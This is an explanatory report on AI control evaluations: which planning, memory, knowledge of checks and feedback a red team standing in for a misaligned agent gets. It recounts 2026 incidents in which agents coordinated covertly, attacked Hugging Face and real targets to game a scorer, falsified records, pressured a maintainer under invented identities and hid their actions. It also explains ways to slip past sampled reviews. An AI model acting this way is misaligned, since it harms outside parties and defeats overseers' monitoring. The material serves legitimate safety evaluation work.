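| How harm combines | What a later copy needs to know | What happens without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Nothing about earlier steps | Each copy can add harm independently |
| Threshold | When enough changes have survived | Copies can reach the threshold but may take unnecessary risks after it |
| Chain | Which steps are complete | Copies have to infer this from the environment |

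Diffuse sandbagging works through many small underperformances that add up, so it requires almost no coordination between tasks or copies. Limiting how plans spread would hardly affect it. Attacks whose steps build on each other depend more on memory, but the agent can often see the effects of earlier steps in the files.

Rederiving a plan works best when the plan is obvious. Suppose a plan involves four choices between two options, and each copy picks the more popular option 90% of the time. Two copies would agree on all four choices only 45% of the time. If each copy picked the more popular option 99% of the time, they would agree on all four 92% of the time. Copies with the same weights will often make similar choices, but differences in their tasks and random variation in their output can still lead them to choose differently.

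Anthropic's February argument covers rederiving a plan as well as communicating one. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was too weak at silent reasoning to rederive a complex sabotage plan frequently and consistently without leaving detectable signs. This argument would fail for a more capable model, or for a plan that took only a step or two of reasoning.

The same distinction applies between generations of models. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* groups hidden flaws in code and poisoned training data together as ways for current models to coordinate with future ones. A later model could exploit a hidden flaw without a message about it if it could find the flaw by reading the code and had its own reason to exploit it. Poisoned data could supply that reason by changing its goals.

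To help separate the two explanations, an evaluator can stop an attack halfway, delete the agent's notes but keep its finished work, and give the next task to a new copy. If the attack usually stops there, the agent was probably relying on the notes for the plan. If new copies continue the attack as often as they did with the notes, they are reconstructing the plan from the work and their own goals, and deleting memory files would give the developer little protection.

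## What agents have done over many steps, in tests and in incidents

On 6 July 2026, OpenAI erased a store of messages that its agents had been leaving for each other without permission. By 8 July, new agents were exchanging messages again, and several hundred of them then attacked another company.

Earlier tests had given some idea of what agents could do over many steps. Tests are easier to interpret than incidents because the researchers choose the goal and can repeat the run. But since the agent is given its goal, tests provide little evidence of what it would do without instructions.

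### Hidden side tasks

In SHADE-Arena, a set of tests, researchers give an agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete unnoticed. Anthropic published results for fourteen models in June 2025. Another model read the record of each run and rated how suspicious it looked. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished both tasks and escaped detection. No model succeeded in more than 30% of runs, and most succeeded in less than 10%. Anthropic attributed these low rates to the difficulty of the tasks.

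A score of this kind mixes skill at the work with skill at hiding. Suppose an agent finishes the ordinary task 70% of the time, finishes the side task 60% of the time and goes undetected 50% of the time, and that these outcomes are independent. Its overall score is 21%. If the first two rates rise to 90% and 80%, the score rises to 36%, although the agent is no better at hiding.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a success rate of 18% when the monitor could read the model's written reasoning, and 16% when the model did not reason in writing. An evaluator would need about 5,600 attempts in each condition to reliably detect a difference that small. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that earlier Claude models did worse on this test when they reasoned in writing, because they revealed the side task by mentioning it, and that Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this.

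An evaluator also needs to know why the other 82% of attempts failed. If the monitor caught them, the developer could have ended the attack. If the agent failed to finish but wasn't caught, it might be able to try again, and eight tries with an 18% chance each would give it an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

According to hugobowne, Anthropic changed *SHADE-Arena* for Mythos Preview by using a stronger monitor, based on Opus 4.6, and counting a run as a success if the agent completed the side task without the monitor flagging it. The stronger monitor would tend to lower the score, while leaving the ordinary task out of the success criterion would tend to raise it. Scores from the two versions therefore can't show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models.

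Weak testing can also make a model look less capable than it is. thezvi notes that Anthropic had limited confidence in a separate test of whether Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions at a chosen rate, because the researchers had probably not drawn out its full ability. Anthropic later found errors in its evaluation and monitoring processes while assessing Mythos Preview. It thought the errors posed no significant safety risk for that model, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

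In SHADE-Arena, the agent receives both goals at the start and pursues them in one trajectory. The scores measure whether a model can carry out a fairly short multi-step attack when told to. Measuring attacks spread over a week of separate tickets would need a different test.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges to measure longer attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes these as simulated networks on which an agent works by itself, over many steps, towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. On one range that takes 32 steps to complete, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, and a later version of it did so in six of ten.

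In February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable but not fully reliable at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and as reliable only at a much smaller set of generally simpler tasks. The result for Opus 4.6 fits that description, since such an agent can get far into an attack without finishing it.

The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two versions with the same 45% chance of finishing would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time if each made ten attempts. Even a real improvement could be small at each step, since under the chain formula 96.3% reliability per step gives three completions in ten and 98.4% gives six.

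These scores measure ability, because the agent is told to attack and the institute records how far it gets. An evaluator could turn the same network into a control evaluation by adding the developer's own checks and recording the first step at which someone could have stopped the attack. An agent able to complete all 32 steps would still fail if it set off an alarm at the fifth and someone responded in time.

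### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR concluded from evidence about ability and opportunity that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not a highly robust one. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored their models. METR also used published documents, its own tests and the findings of a red-team exercise inside Anthropic.

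METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the deployment the agents could have started as "minimal". Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, explains that the agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to make such a deployment withstand a serious investigation.

Companies took part in the assessment voluntarily. A company could withdraw without public notice at any time before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another developer took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact non-public information. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions.

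METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. The assessment from February and March therefore describes older models, and its finding that agents could not make a deployment robust is the one most likely to be out of date.

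### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, presents the results.

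OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal service they all used, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack.

Within three hours of the first message on what became the main message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About seven hours later, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and much more of its budget left. This second agent became a central organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Other agents then passed work on, and of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

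The attack began in earnest early on 11 July. By that afternoon it accounted for most of the board's traffic, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from its logs, about 25 per participating agent.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. The eleven agents that the investigators' software had identified as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI provided, and their campaign collapsed when the runs ended. They had shown that they could coordinate on a large scale, but not that they could keep themselves running against a developer's wishes.

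Erasing the agents' first message store delayed new agents by less than a day once they were running. The messages were lost on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the service with a clean copy after heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. The earliest agents in the investigators' records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were communicating again. They may have worked out the idea afresh, or training may have given them the habit, since researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May.

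### What the agents were trying to achieve

The agents had to break into a benchmark's test programs using one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score.

Within hours the agents could produce the required answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack was aimed at fooling this scorer. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

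This motive explains the attack without assuming a long-held hidden aim. The organiser had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ones running its own task. When the agents it sent to look for a connection found none, it seemed to lose interest, although its record ends soon afterwards. An agent that wanted access to Hugging Face as an end in itself would have had a reason to continue.

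Some behaviour is harder to explain as each agent pursuing its own score. Several agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose, and sometimes pressed them hard. Wijk and colleagues attribute the agents' willingness to join the attack partly to a general inclination to help "peers". One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it, but they did not investigate this.

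The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway, though at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Platformer describes the agents as almost completely averse to alerting a human. An automated search of the records found only three to six agents that briefly considered doing so.

Most of the 700 agents were copies of the same model, in similar situations and reading the same messages, so their decisions about whether to report the attack were far from independent. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 99.9% chance of at least one report. When copies all tend to make the same choice, adding more of them does little to make a report more likely.

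### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 records of individual agents, most of them extremely long. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The analysing agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators did not catch them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. The numbers of messages and participants are therefore approximate, and the conclusions about motive are less certain than the numbers.

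In about 7% of the records, agents had also successfully tested ways to falsify parts of the record. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious, and the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. A safeguard that depends on such records assumes that the agent cannot change them.

About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but during the test OpenAI had switched off the model's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

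The investigators had also agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced it. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, which would include tracing such behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

Cotra, writing on her blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". It was certainly a warning about coordinated attacks, but it showed much less about diffuse threats. The attack took thousands of actions, many of which were strong evidence of wrongdoing, and the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. A person who read one of these records closely would probably have recognised the attack. A model that deliberately did mediocre research would leave no such evidence, so the incident does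 not show how well agents could sustain that kind of sabotage.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Later in July, AISI had an incident of its own while comparing two cyber ranges. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full ability. In ten of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

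| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence), which is above the 3% observed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

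The runs were not independent, so even these percentages are rough. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and other things it had set up. Later agents found and used these, so some of their runs might have been uneventful without the first agent.

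AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, but the agents could all reach the same internet. As in the OpenAI incident, something outside the agents' machines served as their shared memory. Even if an evaluator deletes each machine after a run, state stored elsewhere can therefore affect the next run, so the evaluator also has to check everything else the agents can reach.

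The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already had up to three days to act. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented them from succeeding.

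AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete their assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because in other runs an agent behaved the same way with the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet.

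Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 case its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. When somebody publicly challenged the code, for example, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. This is evidence that an agent can start hiding its actions partway through a task, but not that it had anything to hide when the task began. AISI was also unsure when, or whether, the agent understood that the people were real.

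### Break-ins during misconfigured tests

Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that among 141,006 runs, Anthropic identified three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error at an outside testing firm had left them connected. OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the internet during tests by the same firm.

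Three incidents in Anthropic's 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000, while one in 12 of AISI's runs included unsanctioned actions. But most of Anthropic's runs may have given the model no opportunity to reach a real target. If only 300 of them had an open connection, for example, the rate among those would be 1%. Developers need to know how often agents attack when they can, which can't be calculated from the total number of runs alone.

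The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached real systems and continued its attack. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model, the newest, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have wanted. One case per model is too little evidence of a trend, but these cases show that more capable models do not necessarily go further.

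The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) placed three of the summer's incidents, involving models from both companies, at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), IST asks whether the leading developers have crossed a shared capability threshold. Because models from two developers behaved similarly, it is less likely that a peculiarity of one company's training caused all the incidents.

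### Pursuit of a task or a hidden aim

Monitoring of more ordinary work has found the same kind of motive. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. Even so, if a company's agents produced ten million completions a month, a rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly 1,000 attempts.

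The same monitoring found no sandbagging, but this is much weaker evidence, given Anthropic's own low rating of monitoring as a protection against it.

None of these cases is evidence of a long-held hidden aim. Such evidence might show an agent taking steps that served the same purpose across many unrelated tasks, even when those steps made its assigned work worse. In the incidents, agents spent hours or days on actions they expected to help with their current tasks. The agents that sacrificed their own scores were helping others with similar tasks, and nobody has shown that they had such an aim before the test began.

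The sabotage in the simulations by Lynch and colleagues comes closer to independent motives, but an agent that reacts to its situation may not have had the same aim beforehand.

The incidents also do not rule out hidden aims in other models. A model waiting for a better opportunity would have had good reason not to mount a conspicuous attack just for a test score. It would have been among the agents that behaved well, and the investigations concentrated on those that behaved badly.

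An evaluator could learn more about why agents attack outside targets by giving them solvable and impossible versions of the same tasks, in a closed copy of the environment where the targets are simulated. If agents attacked only when the task was impossible, they would probably be looking for a way to complete it. If they attacked equally often when they could easily solve the task, the evaluator would need another explanation, though a habit learned in training would be as plausible as a hidden aim. If the true attack rates were 20% for impossible tasks and 5% for solvable ones, about 80 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, as long as nothing left behind by one run could affect the next.

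## Which planning, memory and knowledge a red team should be given

OpenAI meant to test isolated agents in July 2026, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. A red team whose copies could not communicate, as OpenAI intended, would have been weaker than the agents it represented. Evaluators face this problem whenever they choose a red team's affordances, because they are rarely certain what the deployed model will be able to know, remember and do.

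### The argument for generous affordances

A control evaluation sets an upper limit on risk only if the red team is at least as capable as the model it represents. If the red team succeeds in 1% of its attempts and the model could succeed in 10%, the developer will underestimate the risk tenfold and won't be able to tell from the results.

A red team's ability depends on what the evaluator lets it do as well as on its skill. Even an excellent programmer could not carry out the attack on the calendar program if the evaluator deleted Tuesday's edit before Thursday's ticket arrived.

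Developers also can't be sure which affordances a model will have after deployment. A company may add a memory feature a month after the test, or a document describing the company's checks may end up in its next model's training data.

Finally, an unnecessary affordance cannot weaken the best possible attack, because the red team can ignore it. Granting too much makes the safeguards look worse than they are, which may waste money, but granting too little makes them look better, and the developer may then deploy a dangerous model. Advocates of generous testing conclude that evaluators should grant an affordance when in doubt.

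The claim that extra affordances do no harm is the weakest part of this argument, because real red teams do not find the best possible attack. A team with three weeks and ten affordances might spend most of its time on unhelpful options and do worse than a team with three affordances. Evaluators can reduce this problem in a test with more affordances by including every attack that worked with fewer.

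The argument also concerns overall ability, so an extra affordance can make up for a lack of skill. A red team that plans worse than the model might still be a fair substitute for it if the team can practise against the checks first.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and three kinds of adversary

A red team should know how the checks work, but not the random draw that decides which actions a reviewer will read. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything except its key is known. The draw is the closest thing to a key in a control evaluation, because a developer can make a new one every day but can't redesign its checks every time somebody describes them in a file that an agent can open.

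The theory of online algorithms makes finer distinctions between opponents. An online algorithm has to answer each request before it sees the next one, much as a reviewer has to approve or reject an action without knowing what the agent will do later. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin et al., 1994) compares three adversaries that choose the requests. All of them know how the algorithm works, but only the adaptive ones see the results of its random choices. Each adversary has to answer its own requests, and the theory compares the algorithm's performance with the adversary's.

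| Adversary | In the theory | A similar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Writes all its requests in advance | Follows a fixed plan, however the safeguards react |
| Adaptive online | Sees the algorithm's earlier answers before each request, but must answer its own request at once | Reacts to each approval or rejection, but commits each action to one route as it goes |
| Adaptive offline | Sees the same answers, but answers its own requests at the end, with hindsight | Reacts in the same way, prepares several routes, and finishes the one whose parts survived |

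The last comparison is the loosest, because hindsight in the theory changes only the cost that the algorithm has to match.

The paging problem shows how much the adversary matters. A computer keeps 100 pages in fast memory, and each request for a page that is not there counts as a miss. An algorithm that makes no random choices cannot guarantee fewer than 100 times the optimal number of misses. Against an oblivious adversary, the best randomised algorithm can guarantee a ratio of about 5.2. A simpler randomised algorithm, RANDOM, keeps the ratio to 100 against an adaptive online adversary, but an adaptive offline adversary can force it up to about 519.

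Ben-David and colleagues proved that random choices do not improve the best possible guarantee against an adaptive offline adversary. However, Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020) showed in *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* that this result does not necessarily hold in distributed systems, so it may not apply to a company whose checks run separately.

If an algorithm makes no random choices, an adversary that sees each answer before its next move (an adaptive adversary) has no advantage over one that plans every move beforehand (an oblivious adversary), because both can work out every answer in advance. In principle, a red team that fully understands a fixed set of checks therefore learns nothing more by seeing their results. When the checks involve chance, the evaluator also has to decide how much of the outcome the red team can see.

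Suppose a reviewer reads ten of the 40 actions in each ticket, chosen at random, and recognises any harmful action among them. If an agent always takes its one harmful action at step 17, the reviewer catches it 25% of the time. An agent that can tell which actions the reviewer has read could wait until the reviewer has read all ten and then take its harmful action. It would get this chance in 75% of tickets, do nothing harmful in the rest, and never get caught.

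The reviewer can remove this advantage by reading each action with an independent 25% probability. An evaluator who tested only the fixed plan would have rated the two review methods as equally good.

### The argument against generosity

Giving the red team an affordance that no real model could have may make good and bad safeguards look the same. Suppose a reviewer reads a random sample of an agent's 40 actions, and the red team can see in advance which ones will be read. It would take its harmful action at a step the reviewer was going to skip, and would succeed whether the reviewer read ten actions or 39. Against an agent without this foresight, the reviewer would miss a single harmful action 75% of the time in the first case and 2.5% in the second.

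Giving the red team too much can also reduce the useful work a developer gets from the agent. Suppose an attack on the calendar program takes 20 harmful actions, and the reviewer would recognise any of them. Reading a random 14% of the agent's 1,000 weekly actions gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. At two minutes per action, that takes less than five hours a week. If an unrealistic affordance lets the red team do the same harm in two actions, the reviewer has to read about 78% for the same chance, which takes 26 hours. The developer might then spend 21 extra hours a week guarding against an attack the agent could not carry out, or decide that the agent is not worth using.

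Computer scientists have faced the same difficulty with online algorithms. Many of these algorithms do much better in practice than their worst-case guarantees, so researchers often study adversaries with limited power instead of worst-case ones.

These objections apply more to relying on a generous test alone than to running one. An evaluator can start with few affordances, add more, and record where each set of safeguards begins to fail. Testing all 256 combinations of eight affordances with 300 attacks each would take 76,800 runs, so three or four well-chosen levels would be more practical.

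### Matching affordances to measured capability

A middle position is to give the red team the abilities the model has shown in tests, plus a safety margin. In its update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic separately assessed how well the model could reason without writing anything down, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. If a model can't plan an attack without writing the plan down, for example, the evaluator could require the red team's model to write its plans down too.

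In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that its evidence of limited ability gave strong reassurance about harm that would require long and highly reliable execution, but less about harm from one-off actions. Such evidence therefore gives an evaluator better grounds for limiting a red team that must complete 50 steps than one that needs a single step.

The main weakness of matching is that measurements may understate what a model can do. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of numerical code 427 times faster using a new scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), more than twice the speedup it achieved with Anthropic's standard setup. The threshold for concern was a 300-fold speedup, so the standard setup alone would have put the model below it.

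The same doubt applies to tests of sabotage. For *SHADE-Arena*, Anthropic tried several prompts but did not train the model for the task, and it acknowledged that the model might have succeeded under other circumstances. Anthropic also found sandbagging harder to rule out in tests of sabotage than in tests of mathematics and software, and an evaluator would use the sabotage tests to choose the red team's affordances.

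Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score too well for the results to be informative. A commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests were already saturated with Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic then relied mainly on a staff survey, in which none of the 16 participants thought the model could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months.

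When an evaluator is unsure whether a model has an affordance, testing with and without it shows how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose the red team succeeds 8% of the time with the affordance and 1% without it. If there is a 10% chance that the model has it, the expected success rate is 1.7%. A developer who could tolerate a 2% success rate would have to show that the chance of the model having the affordance was no higher than about 14%.

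### A human planner in place of the model

In early 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to systems and information and made staff available to answer questions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), his instructions were to imagine he was an evil Claude. The red team therefore had a human's planning ability and far more knowledge of these systems than a Claude model would normally have.

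Rein found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR said that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack. His assessment is more reassuring about a model that attacks repeatedly than about one that needs to succeed only once.

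The exercise also measured how far the models fell short of the human standing in for them. Rein collected 16 good and 16 bad ideas for attacks and asked models to tell them apart. The best model got about 19 of the 32 right (59%), a score that guessing would match or beat about a fifth of the time. A human researcher in the field scored about 90% on 12 of the questions. In a second test, Opus 4.6 needed hints, repeated tries and full details of a check to produce working attacks, unlike strong human red-teamers.

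The gap in the first test is large, but the human result comes from only 12 questions, and getting 11 right is consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 62%. A person also decided which ideas were good, which may have favoured a human with similar training. A model would be marked wrong for recognising the value of an idea that this person had underrated.

Rein said that a substantial part of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the agents not knowing how it worked. If agents could always see the whole system, or had trained on its code, he would expect misaligned ones to get away with critical attacks. The monitoring would therefore fail by Kerckhoffs's standard. It did much better when the red team's affordances matched those of early 2026 models. Anthropic could use the result with more generous affordances as a list of things to repair, and the matched result as a reason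 to continue using the models in the meantime.

A human planner does not guarantee an upper bound either. Rein worked for only three weeks and suspected that at least five to 20 basic weaknesses remained. A model might also run as hundreds of copies. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October 2026. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on the company's internal monitoring and also found new weaknesses.

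### Plans and memory

An evaluator who gives the red team's model a ready-made plan assumes that the deployed model could devise an equally good one, or that someone could supply it with one, perhaps through poisoned training data. To justify withholding a plan, the evaluator would need to show that the model's own plans work much worse than human ones, even after a serious effort to get good plans from it.

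There was some evidence of such a gap in early 2026. Anthropic's staff thought Opus 4.6 persistently struggled to manage week-long tasks by itself. According to 80,000 Hours, the most capable models in METR's study completed almost all of its software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. But Opus 4.7 made no money in any of four runs when it was given $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible.

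A detailed plan matters much more for a concentrated threat, where a few steps must fit together, than for a diffuse one. A model that sandbags on safety research, for example, needs little planning beyond deciding to do slightly worse work. In either case, the red team's model should be free to depart from the plan. Otherwise, the evaluator is testing only against an oblivious adversary.

Giving the red team memory within a task assumes that the agent can read its own record of that task, as nearly every agent can. The red team should have the same context limit and summarising software as the deployed agent. An evaluator could justify granting less memory only if the deployed agent also lost access to its earlier actions. This memory helps most with concentrated attacks that take several steps within one trajectory.

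Giving a red team memory between tasks assumes that something an agent writes in one task can reach an agent in another. A developer's intention to isolate the tasks is not enough reason to withhold this memory from the red team, since agents at both OpenAI and AISI found shared places to leave messages. The developer could test the isolation by planting a harmless marker everywhere an agent can write, ending the task, and having a new agent look for the markers. If the new agent finds even one, the tasks are not isolated.

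This kind of memory matters most for chains of actions spread over several tasks, and it helps little with diffuse harm. Suppose the goal is to spoil 100 out of 10,000 actions. A model without any memory could spoil each action with a probability of 1%, and its total would be within ten of the goal about 70% of the time.

### Signals, coming tasks and timing

A signal shared by all copies is hard to rule out, because the date can serve as one. Agreeing on what the signal means is harder for the copies. If tests showed that separate copies given the same goal and cue rarely responded in a coordinated way, an evaluator could bar the red team from assuming such an agreement. Shared signals matter mostly for concentrated attacks in which several copies must act together or only one may act.

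An evaluator who tells the red team which tasks are coming assumes that the agent can read or predict its queue. The evaluator could withhold this information if the developer assigned tasks at random from a list the agent could not open. The calendar agent could probably see the open tickets.

The secretary problem shows how much an agent can gain from seeing all its tasks in advance. Suppose 100 tasks arrive in random order, one of them offers the best opportunity for an attack, and the agent can attack only once. If it can compare each task only with earlier ones, its best strategy is to let the first 37 pass and then choose the next one that is better than all of those. This finds the best opportunity about 37% of the time, whereas an agent that could see the whole list would always find it. The advantage is much smaller for a diffuse threat, because the harm is spread over many tasks.

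Choosing when to act requires less foresight. Any agent can do honest work until it sees a task suited to an attack, so evaluators should almost always let the red team choose when to act. Anthropic found that models were bad at acting at a specified low rate, but recognising a good opportunity is a different skill, so this finding is not a good reason to withhold the choice. A better reason would be a test in which the model chose tasks no more successfully than chance.

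Choosing which tasks to attack matters most for a concentrated threat, where one good opportunity may be enough. It can also help a diffuse attacker, such as a model that sandbags only on safety research. To avoid hundreds of runs without an attack, an evaluator could let the red team's model read 1,000 tasks, choose the best 30, and attack each ten times. But if the deployed agent would not know its upcoming tasks, the red team should see tasks one at a time and decide whether to attack each before seeing the next.

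### Knowledge of the checks and feedback

Giving the red team knowledge of the checks assumes that the agent can read about them or infer how they work, or that it learned about them in training. To justify withholding this knowledge, the evaluator would need evidence that the agent cannot open the relevant code and documents, and that the model does no better than guessing when asked about the checks. The evaluator would need new evidence for each new model, because the model may have been trained on more recent documents, including published accounts of earlier tests.

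Developers can also change the deployment so that the assumption holds. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. A developer following this advice could block the agent's access to documents about the checks. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more permissions. If any employee can give the agent access to the documents on request, the evaluator should not assume that access will stay blocked.

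Feedback on earlier attempts can replace much of this knowledge. Suppose an agent can introduce ten kinds of flaw, and reviewers always catch nine and never the tenth. The table compares a concentrated attack, which ends if reviewers catch it, with 200 small harmful changes that reviewers treat as honest mistakes.

| What the agent has | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | Average number of 200 changes that survive |
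|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of which flaw reviewers miss | 100% | 200 |
| Feedback after each attempt, but no prior knowledge | 10% | About 195 |
| Neither | 10% | 20 |

In a diffuse attack, feedback from reviews is almost as useful to the red team as knowing the checks from the start. An evaluator can withhold it only by keeping review results out of the agent's files, notes and later tasks. This will often be impossible, because an agent that writes code has to learn why a reviewer rejected its work.

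Giving the red team feedback that the deployed agent would not receive is a large advantage. 80,000 Hours reports that METR observed agents seemed much weaker where trial and error was difficult or risky. An evaluator who allows the red team unlimited tries without consequences therefore removes one of the main weaknesses of current models.

Practice before the test is also meant to make up for skill that the evaluator has failed to draw out of the model. It matters most for concentrated threats, because the attacker may get only one try in deployment. The evaluator should state separately how much practice the red team had and how much feedback it received during the test.

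### Specifications for two deployments

Suppose one company uses an agent to draw charts from sales data. For each task, the agent receives a copy of the data and a question, takes at most 20 actions in a container with no network connection, and returns a chart. The developer then deletes the container, and no later task uses the chart. Another company uses the calendar agent, which keeps its notes and project files, reads the ticket queue and receives reviewers' comments. Its developer does a full audit every four weeks.

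| Affordance | Chart agent's red team | Calendar agent's red team |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | Written by a person, open to revision | Written by a person, open to revision |
| Memory within a task | Full record | Same record and summaries as the deployed agent |
| Memory between tasks | None, if the marker test finds none | Notes, project files and closed tickets |
| Signal shared by copies | The date | The date and anything in shared files |
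| Knowledge of coming tasks | None | The ticket queue |
| Knowledge of the checks | Their design, but not the random draws | Their design, but not the random draws |
| Choice of when to act | Accepts or passes over each task as it arrives | Any time in the four weeks |
| Feedback on earlier attempts | None during the test, practice beforehand | Reviewers' comments, practice beforehand |

Both red teams know how the checks work because neither developer could easily show that its next model would lack this knowledge. The evaluators should repeat some of the attacks without this knowledge and with plans the model wrote itself. The difference in results would show how much the safeguards depend on secrecy and on the model's poor planning.

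A concentrated attack by the chart agent fits within one task. The agent might falsify a chart that a major decision depends on, or try to escape the container. If 300 such attacks all failed, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. To detect a diffuse loss of quality of a tenth of a standard deviation, the evaluator would need about 1,600 tasks per group, as calculated earlier.

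For the calendar agent, one attack may take all four weeks and 100 tickets. If 20 full-length attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Three hundred failed attacks would lower that limit to 1%, but they would require 30,000 tickets.

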